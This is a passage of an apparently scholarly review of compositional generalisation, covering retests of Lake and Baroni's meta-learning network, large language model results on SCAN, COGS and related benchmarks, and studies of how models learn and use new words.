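Willkomm and colleagues retrained the transformer from scratch and also trained an LSTM with a separate memory for the study examples. When each network gave its most probable answer to each query, the transformer scored 95.2% on the validation episodes and the LSTM 87.8%, and both reproduced every study example. The researchers also tested the three released networks, which had similar limitations.

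The averages hide large differences between types of query. Both networks scored above 99% on queries with no function and on queries whose main function takes one colour word. On queries whose main function joins two strings of any length, as "kiki" does, the transformer scored 74.0% and the LSTM 48.9%. The four types on which both networks scored above 90% make up 74.2% of the validation queries, so they dominate the averages. In training, 76.5% of queries needed at most one function.

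### Longer queries within the practised range

The training queries had between one and eight words. As the length of new queries rose from two words to eight, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%. All the answers had at most eight circles, and the networks still reproduced at least 99% of the study examples.

Longer queries might come from harder grammars, so Willkomm and colleagues also kept the grammars and study examples the same while changing the length. The transformer's accuracy on queries with functions still fell, from 92.7% at three words to 67.1% at eight. It even made mistakes on lists of colour words, which contain no functions and require only knowing what each word means. It got 98.8% of the lists right when they repeated one word eight times, but only 64.0% when they mixed several words.

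Scores also depended on how a query divided into parts. On seven-word queries with a function that swaps the strings on either side of it, the transformer scored 74–78% when one string was a single word and 36–51% when both were longer.

Accuracy fell sharply outside the training range. The transformer got 16.3% of nine-word queries right, and fewer than 1% at ten words or more. When Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight circles of a longer answer, both networks gave a probability of at least 0.98 to ending the answer there. The transformer had trained with 14 study examples, and its accuracy on new queries fell to 2% when it was given 40. With 40, it could hardly copy the study examples either, so the problem seems to be the length of the input rather than a failure to combine rules.

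The decline inside the range follows the amount of practice, since 69% of the training queries had two to four words and only 8% had six or more. It is less clear whether the decline counts against the network's systematicity, because people also make more mistakes on longer problems, and Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a speaker who knows the rules can run out of memory. Without human scores at each length, the decline can't show that the network differs from people.

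### Rules of a kind never practised

Changing the form of a rule is a better test because the queries can stay short. In the training grammars, a function word always comes directly after its first argument. Functions have one or two arguments, use all of them, and produce at least two circles from single colour words. Willkomm and colleagues broke one or more of these conventions at a time. They used single colour words as arguments, so one study example was enough to show what the function did.

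The table gives the accuracy of both networks on new queries, and how often the transformer reproduced the study examples that used the changed rule.

| Rule in the study examples | Transformer, new queries | LSTM, new queries | Transformer, study examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function between two words | 95% | 86% | 100% |
| Familiar input form with a familiar seven-part output, paired for the first time | 95% | 89% | 100% |
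| Function word before its only argument | 45% | 30% | 91% |
| Function word before both arguments | 13% | 19% | 69% |
| Function word after both arguments | 15% | 29% | 68% |
| Three arguments | 34% | 35% | 100% |
| First argument twice, second ignored | 31% | 23% | 100% |
| One argument, left unchanged | 6% | 34% | 38% |
| First of two arguments only | 1% | 1% | 24% |

The second row is a control, in which the rules were new pairings of halves that had each appeared in training. The networks did as well on these as on familiar rules. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks put new words into practised patterns instead of working out rules. However, the control is less demanding than it looks, because a long output leaves room only for single words as arguments, so examples of the new pairings look just like examples of some rules from training.

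Some rows are hard to interpret because the transformer scored low on copying. If it can't reproduce a study example, its failure on a new query may have nothing to do with generalisation. The rows for three arguments and for an ignored argument don't have this problem. In both, the transformer copied all the examples but still got about two thirds of the new queries wrong.

When a simple query began with a function word, the most common mistake was to output one circle for each word, including the function word. People make similar one-to-one errors, but the network trained only on correct answers made this mistake at least as often, so training on human-like errors does not explain it.

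In another test, a colour word such as "dax" stood for two circles, BLUE YELLOW, and never appeared alone in the study examples. A learner could work out its meaning from longer instructions. If "wif" is green, then "dax wif" with the answer BLUE YELLOW GREEN shows what "dax" contributes. Both networks identified the hidden word every time when it stood for one circle, but when it stood for two, they always answered with a single circle. In 328 of the 1,000 episodes, the transformer correctly reproduced all 14 study examples, including the ones with "dax" in them, and still gave one circle for "dax" alone, so no single grammar fits all its answers in those episodes.

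### Two rules in one query

The most important test uses only practised kinds of rule. Willkomm and colleagues gave the networks languages with two functions that each join the strings on either side. Function f swaps them, like "kiki", and function g keeps them in order:

- ⟦x₁ f x₂⟧ → ⟦x₂⟧ ⟦x₁⟧
- ⟦x₁ g x₂⟧ → ⟦x₁⟧ ⟦x₂⟧

Let a, b and c be colour words and A, B and C their colours. The instruction "a f b g c" could mean two things. If g applies first, it joins b and c, and f then swaps a with the pair, giving B C A. If f applies first, the answer is B A C. The study examples show which function applies first by including one instruction of this form and one of the form "a g b f c". In one version of each language, g applies before f in both examples, as multiplication comes before addition in arithmetic.

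The test query was "a f b g c f d":

1. "b g c" gives B C.
2. "a f" swaps a with this pair, giving B C A.
3. "f d" swaps all three with d, giving D B C A.

Willkomm and colleagues also split the problem into two shorter queries with the same study examples. The inner query was the first part of the instruction. The outer query was the full instruction with that part replaced by colour words for its correct result, so its answer was the same as the full instruction's. They tested 5,000 sets of three queries, each containing the full instruction, the inner query and the outer query.

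| Query | Correct answer | Transformer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inner: a f b g c | B C A | 100% |
| Outer: b c a f d | D B C A | 98.8% |
| Whole: a f b g c f d | D B C A | 0% |

In the other version of each language, f applies before g, and the researchers used the query "a g b f c g d", for which the answer is A C B D. The transformer got both parts right every time but the whole query right in 2.6% of cases.

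The network always reproduced all 14 study examples. For each set of examples, the researchers had also checked every grammar the training program could generate and confirmed that all those fitting the examples gave the same answers to the queries, so ambiguity can't explain the failures.

Query length can't explain the failures either, because the transformer was perfect on "a f b f c f d", which has the same number of words and functions. Its most common answer to the whole query, in 80.5% of cases, was D C B A, which would be correct if g were another f. The released network trained only on correct answers also failed on every whole query, but it made different mistakes. In 54.0% of cases it answered as though f came before g, although it had answered the shorter instructions correctly.

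These were the transformer's worst results on queries with three functions. Its accuracy on other mixtures of f and g ranged from 26.1% to 98.8%, so it does not always fail when it has to combine rules. But this uneven success resembles the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn say people do not show. The test does not show such gaps for the LSTM, which got both parts right in only 6.9% of cases.

The network writes each answer without intermediate steps and cannot refer to its answers to other queries. Woydt and colleagues consider this a major weakness of the training method, and think a learner should be able to check its rules against the examples and correct them. If the network could write down B C A before continuing, the remaining problem would resemble the outer query, which it nearly always gets right. Pruthi and colleagues found a similar difference between models that write only the final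 result and models that write each step.

### What Lake and Baroni had conceded

Lake and Baroni had stated that a new episode must be in-distribution with respect to the training episodes, and several of the failures follow from this limit. Under it, the network would be expected to have trouble with answers of more than eight circles, function words in new positions, and colour words that stand for two circles. These results show how narrow the network's ability is, but they do not contradict the original paper.

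Willkomm and colleagues argue that the network's failure on the two-rule test concerns systematicity rather than productivity, because the query length, the answer length and both kinds of rule all lie within the range of the training data. Lake and Baroni had claimed that the network was systematic, but had already reported that it failed on productivity.

A defender could reply that the test items, though within the range of the training data, were not typical of it. Long queries with several functions were uncommon in training, and the researchers wrote the study examples to a fixed plan instead of sampling them as the original program did. The network may therefore have had too little practice with this arrangement. That explanation is reasonable, but it concedes much of the point at issue, because someone who has learned two rules and the order in which they apply does not need to practise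 every arrangement of them.

Irie and Lake would presumably recommend more practice. Willkomm and colleagues expect that practising "a f b g c f d" would teach the network one more structure but not how to derive new ones. They suggest training a network on a wider range of grammars to see whether the failure disappears or moves to other combinations. They did not run this experiment, which would be more informative than another retest of the existing networks.

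All of the retests used small networks, and Willkomm and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Doubling the width of the transformer raised its validation score by 2.1 percentage points, and adding layers did not consistently help, so network size probably does not explain the remaining errors on that benchmark. But they did not report results on the two-rule test for larger networks, and their suggestion that large language models may have an analogous problem needs evidence from those models.

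The other limit is that nobody knows how people would do on the changed rules or the two-rule queries. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their results therefore do not refute the claim that the network makes mistakes where people do. Many people might well get "a f b g c f d" wrong on a first attempt. The lack of human results matters more for the claim that the network is human-like than for the claim to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because they demanded a mechanism that guarantees systematicity, and a method that produces these failures does not guarantee it.

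Neither Lake nor Baroni appears to have published a reply to the retests, although Goodale and Mascarenhas first circulated their criticism in 2023.

### Compositionality as a learned skill

Defenders of the network can also question how systematic people are. Russin and colleagues raised this possibility before the two most recent retests, in response to the limit that Lake and Baroni had conceded. If people can generalise to entirely new kinds of problem, that limit makes the network a poor model of them. But people may have a similar limit, and handle new combinations only in domains for which evolution or earlier learning has prepared them.

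On this view, a person who learns "dax" in a minute is drawing on years of practice with new words. Even if they have never seen "dax twice", they have often combined new words with familiar ones. The network's training episodes would be its equivalent of that practice. It would then be unfair to expect the network to handle function words in unfamiliar positions, because people might also fail on tasks far enough from their experience.

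Russin and colleagues cite several findings that fit this account. People learn categories more easily when the categories match features they already know, and in some motor tasks they reliably fail to generalise beyond what they have practised. Russin and colleagues also add to the evidence that children improve with age, noting that the ability to learn and reason from information held in mind matures late. None of these findings measures the extent of a person's ability to combine words.

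*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* provides further support. In its experiments, a network that had practised on related tasks reproduced the compositional generalisation that people had shown in a recent study, even though ordinary training through changes to the weights failed. This shows that practice can produce human-like results on that task, but not that people acquire the ability in the same way.

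The account is difficult to test because nobody has a record of everything a person has experienced. Russin and colleagues admit that it is hard to establish whether a task is truly new to someone, and hope that video and audio recordings made from a child's point of view will help. Without such a record, a defender of the account can explain any human success by supposing that the person had practised something similar.

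The reply works best for the unfamiliar rule forms, where the network had no relevant practice. It is weaker for the two-rule test, because the transformer had practised both kinds of rule and could answer both parts of the query. The reply would cover this case only if people also got the parts right and the whole wrong. Researchers could test this by giving participants the same 14 study examples and three queries, much as Lake and Baroni did with their original language.

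## Large language models on the same tests

The networks in those retests had practised only on small invented languages. Large language models have had far more varied practice, because they are pre-trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Irie and Lake thought that such text might itself teach a model to compose with new words. Researchers can check this without further training by giving the model a prompt, which is an input text with a few worked examples followed by a question, so that the model has to learn the task in context.

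### Least-to-most prompting

SCAN's length split defeated early language models when the prompt contained only commands and their answers. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got much further by having the model break each command into shorter ones and solve those in order. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice":

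1. The model receives eight worked examples of breaking up commands, followed by the new command. It writes a list: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. A second prompt contains 14 worked examples of commands with their actions, followed by "look right". The model answers RTURN LOOK.
3. This answer stays in the prompt, and the next command on the list follows. For "look around right", the model only has to repeat its last answer four times.
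4. The model works down the list in this way and then answers the full command by joining answers it has already written.

The final answer has 26 actions, more than any training answer in the length split. To keep the prompts short, Zhou and colleagues had the model write repetitions as multiplications, such as "LOOK" * 2, and used a small program to expand them.

They compared the method with two simpler ones that used the same 14 commands. One gave the model only the commands and their actions. The other, chain of thought, added an explanation to each worked example so that the model would explain its answer before giving it. The table shows accuracy on the length split for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The scores for text-davinci-002 come from a random sample of 100 commands.

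| Method | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain of thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

The best model made only 13 mistakes. In seven it treated "after" as "and", and in the other six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around". In one of those six, it interpreted "run around right" correctly but then repeated the turn and run nine times instead of 12 (4 × 3).

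The 99.7% owes much to how the prompts were written. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 commands to cover the meaning of every SCAN command and explained how the parts join, so the model only had to apply the rules. The method did equally well on SCAN's other splits, but those results don't show whether the model can combine a verb it has seen only on its own, because "jump left" was one of the 14 examples. The 99.7% is better evidence of productivity, since the model applied the rules to thousands of commands longer than its examples.

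Length still mattered on another task, which was to join the last letters of the words in a list. Given examples with two and three words, least-to-most prompting scored 94% on four-word lists and 74% on twelve-word lists, while chain-of-thought prompting fell from 84% to 32%. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* extended the least-to-most method to CFQ, using 1% of its training data.

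### GPT-4 on the language that people learned

In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4 the 14 study instructions and ten queries of their human experiment, with ten different assignments of words to colours and functions. Its score depended heavily on how they arranged the prompt:

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordered from shortest to longest output, all queries together | 58% |
| Ordered study examples, one query per prompt | 39% |
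| Best result after five practice episodes in the prompt | 33% |
| Random order, all queries together | 14% |

People had scored 80.7%. They had seen the functions one at a time, so ordered examples seem the fairer comparison, but Lake and Baroni pointed out that ordering the queries as well gave GPT-4 hints about the length of each answer. The fall to 14% suggests that GPT-4 did not know the rules, because reordering the examples does not change the evidence they contain. The five practice episodes from the MLC network's training data didn't help GPT-4.

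These scores come from a 2023 model and are weak evidence about current ones. Results on planning problems show how quickly such scores can become outdated. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested successive models on newly created problems. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 roughly matched the strongest conventional planning programs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems, compared with 234 for the best conventional program.

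### Sixteen models, with and without reasoning

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 language models on nine tasks that require working out a pattern from examples. The tasks included SCAN, COGS and MiniSCAN, a version of the instruction task that people had learned. MiniSCAN has 14 study examples and the same three functions as the human experiment, but it uses invented words for the outputs as well as the inputs. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

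| Test | Examples in the prompt | Direct answers, average | After reasoning, average | Best direct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 5–8 | 62.8% | 60.0% | 93.1% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| MiniSCAN | 14 | 20.9% | 17.2% | 47.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| COGS | 10 | 19.7% | 14.9% | 36.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

The COGS scores are not comparable with those of networks trained on the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues drew their ten examples from the COGS test data, so the queries did not differ from the examples in any controlled way. Ten examples also show only a fraction of the notation, which the trained networks learned from 24,155 examples, so a model could fully understand a sentence and still fail to guess the notation COGS uses for its meaning.

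Reasoning lowered every model's score on COGS. On SCAN, it raised the scores of four of the 16 models, including GPT-4o mini, which rose from 51.0% to 57.4%. Zheng and colleagues traced the losses to two causes.

The first was the distance that the reasoning puts between the examples and the answer. The models seemed to make less use of examples that were further away. To separate distance from content, the researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this text grew longer. When they moved a model's reasoning to the start of the prompt, before the examples, accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below that of direct answers.

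The models were also bad at stating the rules. Zheng and colleagues tested six models separately on inferring the rules of MiniSCAN and on applying rules given in the prompt, and the models were worse at inferring rules than at applying them. They succeeded at both for only 5.3% of the queries, yet answered 16.7% correctly when they reasoned step by step. Many correct answers must therefore have followed a wrong account of the rules. The researchers suggest that the models also pick up patterns without stating them, and that a mistaken explanation interferes with this.

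This helps reconcile the 2025 study with the success of least-to-most prompting. Zhou and colleagues' worked examples contained the reasoning, so the model only had to imitate it, whereas the models in the 2025 study received only inputs and outputs and had to find the rules themselves.

Three models trained to reason at length, o1-mini, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, also did poorly on COGS, scoring between 11% and 24%. Four large models that answered directly scored between 20% and 36%. Across the three tasks on which Zheng and colleagues compared the two groups, the reasoning models wrote about 40 times as much text.

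### Scores from 2026

No published study seems to have tested a leading 2026 model on SCAN, COGS, SLOG or the instruction task by prompting. This gap matters because the models in the 2025 study are several generations old and reasoning models have improved greatly since.

The available recent scores come from smaller models that researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on the benchmarks. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both released in 2024. They first trained the models to reproduce the correct outputs, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more likely.

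| Benchmark | After ordinary fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 12–18% | 18–23% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69–78% | 71–79% |
| COGS | 81–82% | 83–84% |

Pre-training seems to have helped very little on the length split, where the best recurrent network of 2018 had already scored 20.8%. The COGS scores are close to the 81% that a well-trained transformer reached without pre-training. Fu and Liu found that the ordinarily fine-tuned models often fell back on patterns frequent in training. This may explain why a model pre-trained on much of the internet does no better on long commands, since fine-tuning on short ones teaches it to write short answers. The finding is weaker evidence of what the same model could do with the rules in its prompt.

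### Answers that may already be online

Even a perfect score from a current model would be hard to interpret. SCAN, COGS and the grammars that generate them are public, and Lake and Baroni's supplement includes a full GPT-4 prompt for the instruction task. A model trained on this material may have stored particular answers or learned the grammar, and in either case a correct answer need not be a new combination. Researchers call this contamination, and Zheng and colleagues suspected it to some extent for SCAN.

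The "jump" split has a similar problem, because training data that excluded SCAN would still contain "jump twice" many times in ordinary English.

The models score much lower on MiniSCAN than on SCAN, which is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it. SCAN words such as "twice" and "left" keep their English meanings, which a model may legitimately use, while every word of MiniSCAN is unfamiliar. Long invented words are also harder to copy exactly.

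*From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to join a word stem to the right ending. For each prompt, a program builds stems from 36 beginnings, nine vowels and 22 final parts (7,128 possible stems), draws new endings, and chooses which combination to withhold. Because the vocabulary is new each time and the stem in the question never appears in the examples, a model cannot succeed by recalling a fixed pairing of stems and endings.

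*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) directly checks for memorised answers to tasks with invented rules, such as a rule that changes English word order. The checks included searching the web for the wording of the rules and testing whether short word sequences in eight large text collections would predict the correct answers. These checks are most informative for rules that produce sentences very unlike English. If a rule leaves long stretches of a sentence intact, those stretches may well occur in the collections.

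Replacing the words in the instruction task does not change its rules. Its functions were published in 2019, so a model could have learned the whole set and needed only to match them to the unfamiliar words. This resembles the objection to the MLC network's validation episodes, where nearly all the function combinations had occurred in training. A cleaner test would change the rules as well as the words, and check that a person can still work out the rules from the examples.

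### Right on the parts, wrong on the whole

Contamination is less of a problem for tests that compare a model's performance on two tasks separately with its performance on the two combined. If the model can do each task alone but not both together, memorised answers do not explain the failure.

Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, tested models on two simple tasks with made-up notation. An asterisk before a word means the model should write it in capitals, and brackets around two words mean it should swap them. The prompt gave examples of each task separately, and the models then had to do both at once, as in "( * bell * ford )", where the answer is FORD BELL. Llama 2 70B scored 100% on each task alone and 37% on the combination. It scored 100% when the prompt included examples of the combination, so it could produce such answers.

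The same model scored 97% when the two tasks applied to different parts of the input, as in "684 cat", where it had to add one to the number and capitalise the word. Xu and colleagues concluded that models combine tasks well when they can handle each part of the input separately, but often fail when one operation must be applied to the result of another. Larger models were not reliably better at combinations of this second kind. However, the examples did not explain the combined notation, and a person might also have hesitated over it.

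Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the same kind of failure with facts, arithmetic and translation. In one task, the model must give the birth year of a book's author from the book's title. The compositionality gap is the share of items on which the model gets the combination wrong, among those where it gets every step right. On four tasks, the gap shrank from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion weights, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. It was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without such reasoning and 31% with it.

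The improvement is unsurprising, because reasoning lets a model write down the author's name before it looks for the year. Least-to-most prompting similarly keeps earlier answers in the prompt. But reasoning did not close the gap, even though these prompts included ten worked examples of the combination.

These failures also occur when models know the facts they need to combine. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports tests limited to cases in which a model reliably knew each separate fact. Models still failed to chain the facts, and two training methods that left models equally good at the single facts produced very different results on the chains. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models answered both halves of a two-step question correctly but missed the whole question in up to 18% of cases.

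In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a strong model to divide each of 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps. They then tested six models on each step alone, and on the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with both the list and the answers to the steps. For 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every step it was tested on but never the whole problem, even when given the answers to the steps. Excluding problems with suspected grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

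These percentages are not estimates of how often models fail in general, because the researchers selected problems that one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in all eight attempts although it had solved each step at least once. One success in eight attempts is also a generous standard for saying that a model can do a step. The researchers withheld the final step, which joins the others, because its answer would have given away the solution. Some failures may therefore come from a final step that the model could not do even in isolation.

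Software around the model can do some of the combining. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness, a program that controls a language model's input and actions. Their harness keeps a long text outside the prompt and lets the model write code that splits the text and passes the pieces to further calls of the model. Each call then handles a short, familiar problem even when the whole task is new. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, the system also did well on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without the harness improved less on them.

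This method closely resembles least-to-most prompting, except that the model learns how to divide the task instead of copying a person's examples. It is unclear whether this counts as systematic generalisation by a neural network, because the model writes a symbolic program, and loops in that program extend the solution to longer inputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reasonably cite such a system in support of their own position.

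### How many combined examples fine-tuning needs

The other remedy is to train the model on combinations. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) measured how many combinations are needed. Their models received three pairs of coloured grids and had to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The programming language had 119 basic operations, such as rotating or recolouring a grid. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 examples with one operation and between 0 and 250 examples with two. They counted a two-operation problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts produced a program that also worked on 22 further pairs.

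With no two-operation examples, the model solved 0% of the two-operation problems. With 100 examples it solved 18.3%, or 16.4% if a run that failed to train properly is included, and with 250 it solved 33.6%. A model four times the size solved 36.6% with 250 examples. The solved problems covered 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the test, which suggests that the model had learned something about combining operations and had not only memorised pairs.

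The examples helped only if they required two operations. Mirroring a grid from left to right and then from top to bottom does not, because a single rotation by 180 degrees has the same effect. When Ma and Anand used 100 examples with a one-step equivalent, the model solved at most 1% of the test problems. A program that does require two steps can still look simpler if the three grids happen to be symmetrical, and choosing grids to rule this out raised the score from 6.9% to 18.3%. Pruthi and colleagues had found a similar problem with tests, which their models passed by reusing a familiar function that happened to give the right result.

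After training on 250 two-operation examples, the model solved only 2.2% of problems that needed three operations. Reinforcement learning did not make up for a lack of two-operation examples, since a model trained only on single operations still solved at most 1% of two-operation problems after it. Ma and Anand turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning in the main experiments, so the results measure how well it combines operations when it must write the program immediately.

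## How language models use words they have just learned

Language models meet new words all the time, because people keep coining them after a model's training data ends. A model that reads the definition of a new word can repeat it, or put it into a stock sentence, without having learned the word as a speaker would. Linguists look for productive use, which means extending a word or pattern to new cases as speakers do, and holding back where speakers do. (This differs from productivity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, which concerns length and nesting.)

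### Six tests of a new word

In 1958, the psycholinguist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a bird-like creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two of the creatures and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "There are two". Children who answered "wugs" could not have remembered that plural, because they had never heard it. English speakers also match the ending to the sound of a new word, so they end "wugs" with a "z" sound, as in "dogs", but would end the plural of an invented word like "wuck" with an "s" sound, as in "ducks". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes this as evidence that speakers apply a rule instead of retrieving the plural from memory. But a speaker could also arrive at "wugs" by copying "bugs", so the test doesn't prove that there is a rule.

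Adding an ending is only one of the things a speaker can do with a new word. The tests below run roughly from those that a learner can pass by copying to those where copying is no help:

- Using the word in a sentence. After reading that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the learner writes a sentence about people who screeg.
- Inflecting it, as in one wug and two wugs.
- Using it in a grammatical role not yet shown. Someone who has met "A dax needs two people" can also understand "sitting in the dax".
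- Drawing an inference from it. If Jim corked the glempkit, a glempkit is probably a container.
- Combining it with another new expression. Suppose that "to dance with the deer" means to have a deep conversation and "to drown the cables" means to overwhelm communication. Anyone who drowns the cables will then find it hard to dance with the deer.
- Withholding it where speakers would. A speaker who learns the adjective "asneld" may say "the cat that was asneld" but avoid "the asneld cat", as with "asleep".

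The order is not strict. A child can form "wugs" without knowing what a wug is, so inflection mostly tests knowledge of form. Knowing when not to use a word is difficult because neither a definition nor example sentences show which uses speakers avoid.

### Sentences and word endings

OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 the easiest of these tests in 2020. They defined an invented word and asked for a sentence that used it. GPT-3's sentences were plausible. For "screeg", it wrote of people who "screeghed at each other", adding a past-tense ending but also a stray "h" and a preposition that the definition did not require. The demonstration covered only a handful of words and had no human comparison, so it showed that a model could do this but not how reliably.

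*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a version of Berko's test for models, in several languages, with 30 invented words made by changing the first consonant of real ones. The number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. This suggests that models inflect new words well in languages for which they have seen a lot of text.

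A harder version uses an irregular pattern. In a 2015 experiment, 107 native Spanish speakers saw two forms of each of 15 invented verbs and had to produce a third. The last consonant of the stem differed between the two forms, as in "bus-" and "but-". *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports the same test on transformers trained on Spanish verb forms. The models learned the irregular pattern of real verbs, but none extended it to invented verbs as people did.

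### Grammatical roles from one sentence

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained models specifically to learn words from context. Their method, Minnow, applies the idea behind Lake and Baroni's invented languages to ordinary English. Each episode consists of several sentences, usually five, that use the same word, with a placeholder replacing it. For "ski", one sentence might be "Susie learned to ___ last winter". The model learns to predict the sentences one word at a time. The placeholder is the same in every episode, so its meaning has to come from the earlier sentences in that episode.

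The researchers first trained two kinds of small model from scratch, one on 5.8 million tokens of speech to children and the other on 7.8 million tokens of mixed text. Both amounts are similar to what a child hears in a year. The test gave a model four unfamiliar words, each with four example sentences, and the model had to choose which word belonged in a further sentence. The two kinds scored 72% and 77%, where guessing would score 25%. Llama 3 8B, which was trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78%.

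Irie and Lake wanted someone to train a network on episodes that resemble a child's experience. Minnow comes close in the amount of training text, but children don't hear five sentences in a row about the same unfamiliar word, so the researchers still had to design the episodes.

A model can pass the matching test by matching topics, since a sentence about snow probably goes with others about mountains. Wang, Jiang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with unrelated topics. One sentence, "A ___ needs two people", shows that a new word is a noun, and another, "She ___ at the group", shows that a different new word is a verb. The model has to choose which new word fits "Keep everyone else company by sitting in the ___". This is the ability that Hadley illustrated with the girl and the otter. Llama 3 8B scored 64% before fine-tuning with Minnow and 83% after, while guessing would score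 50%.

The fine-tuning changed only the vectors for the placeholder and for a marker between sentences. Llama 3 must therefore already have had most of the grammatical knowledge it needed, and the training mainly taught it to treat the placeholder as a word to be learned. Part of the gain may also have arisen because the unmodified model was at a disadvantage: it saw an invented word such as "dax", whose spelling could have suggested a misleading meaning.

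The fine-tuned model's own sentences were less convincing. After learning "hittites" from four sentences, it correctly wrote that they were a people who lived in the area of Turkey, but one of the four sentences had mentioned Turkey. In another attempt, it credited Hittite alchemists with popularising a symbol whose earliest known example is Egyptian. A fine-tuned model that learned "swiz" from a single sentence about a disappointed collector and an antique watch defined it as something not genuine, which is close but misses that a swiz is a trick.

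### New Korean words

Models may already know the words in such tests, since "ski" and "Hittites" are common in their training text. To address this, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 Korean neologisms, estimated when each had first appeared, and tested 21 models on words from before and after the end of each model's training data. Many Korean neologisms are abbreviations, such as "gapbunssa" (a sudden awkward silence), which keeps one syllable from each of three words.

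The models had to define each word twice, first from the word alone and then with one sentence that used it. In another test, they chose which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence. The table shows average accuracy for the 13 closed models, which are available only through their makers, and the eight open models, which anyone can download.

| Task | Closed, older words | Closed, newer words | Open, older words | Open, newer words |
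|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define from the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define with one example sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose the word for a gap | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

Giving the closed models a single sentence nearly tripled the share of newer words they could define, but they still failed on more than two thirds of these words. Scores for choosing a word were much higher, at 85.9% even for words the model had been unable to define. This is weaker evidence that a model has learned the word, because it can often find the right answer by eliminating the others. Another language model graded the definitions and agreed with a human rater 81% of the time.

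Models were better at defining new words whose parts showed their meaning. They defined 37% of official and institutional terms from the word alone, but only 27% of colloquial ones. Two thirds of the institutional terms are phrases whose parts supply the meaning, such as "rested youth" for a young person outside the labour force, while half of the colloquial terms are blends and abbreviations that leave out some of their parts. An example sentence added 20 to 21 percentage points for colloquial terms and 13 for institutional ones. The models could therefore use a new word's parts to work out its meaning when those parts were visible, and relied more on context when they were not.

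Kim and colleagues also asked models to coin words. Given the parts of a word that people had coined, a model combined them by the same method in 82% of cases, but it rarely produced exactly the same word. When four copies of a model talked in a simulated community, without being told to coin anything, 32% of the names they settled on were abbreviations, compared with 16% of the corresponding human coinages. The prompt listed ways of forming Korean words, and changing that list changed how often the models abbreviated, so the higher rate may be due as much to the set-up as to the models' habits.

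### Combining invented idioms

Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Dancing with Deer*, tested inference and combination with ten invented idioms. They gave GPT-4o the meaning of each idiom and one example, then asked it to interpret a use with different wording. For "dance with the deer", the new use was "I don't think they were dancing with the same herd of deer", which GPT-4o explained as meaning that the people's passions or perspectives differed. It interpreted all ten new uses correctly.

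The researchers then wrote ten questions that each involved more than one of the idioms. One began with the premise that dancing with the deer requires only clear instructions, followed by "If the cables were dry, are they likely dancing with different species of deer?" The possible answers were yes, no and not enough information. GPT-4o got seven of the ten questions right and the reasoning model o1 got six. GPT-4o's answers also varied when the wording of a prompt changed slightly. It agreed with the most common human answer 58% of the time, compared with an average of 80.6% for people.

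The grading makes the gap hard to interpret. The researchers accepted any answer with a reasonable justification. On the question about dry cables, their three human participants gave two different answers, and the researchers accepted both. GPT-4o and o1 also gave those two answers, but the researchers marked both models wrong because of their explanations. Two of the three participants were also researchers on the study. The experiment, which the researchers call exploratory, suggests that combining two new meanings is harder for these models than using one.

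### Coercion and preemption

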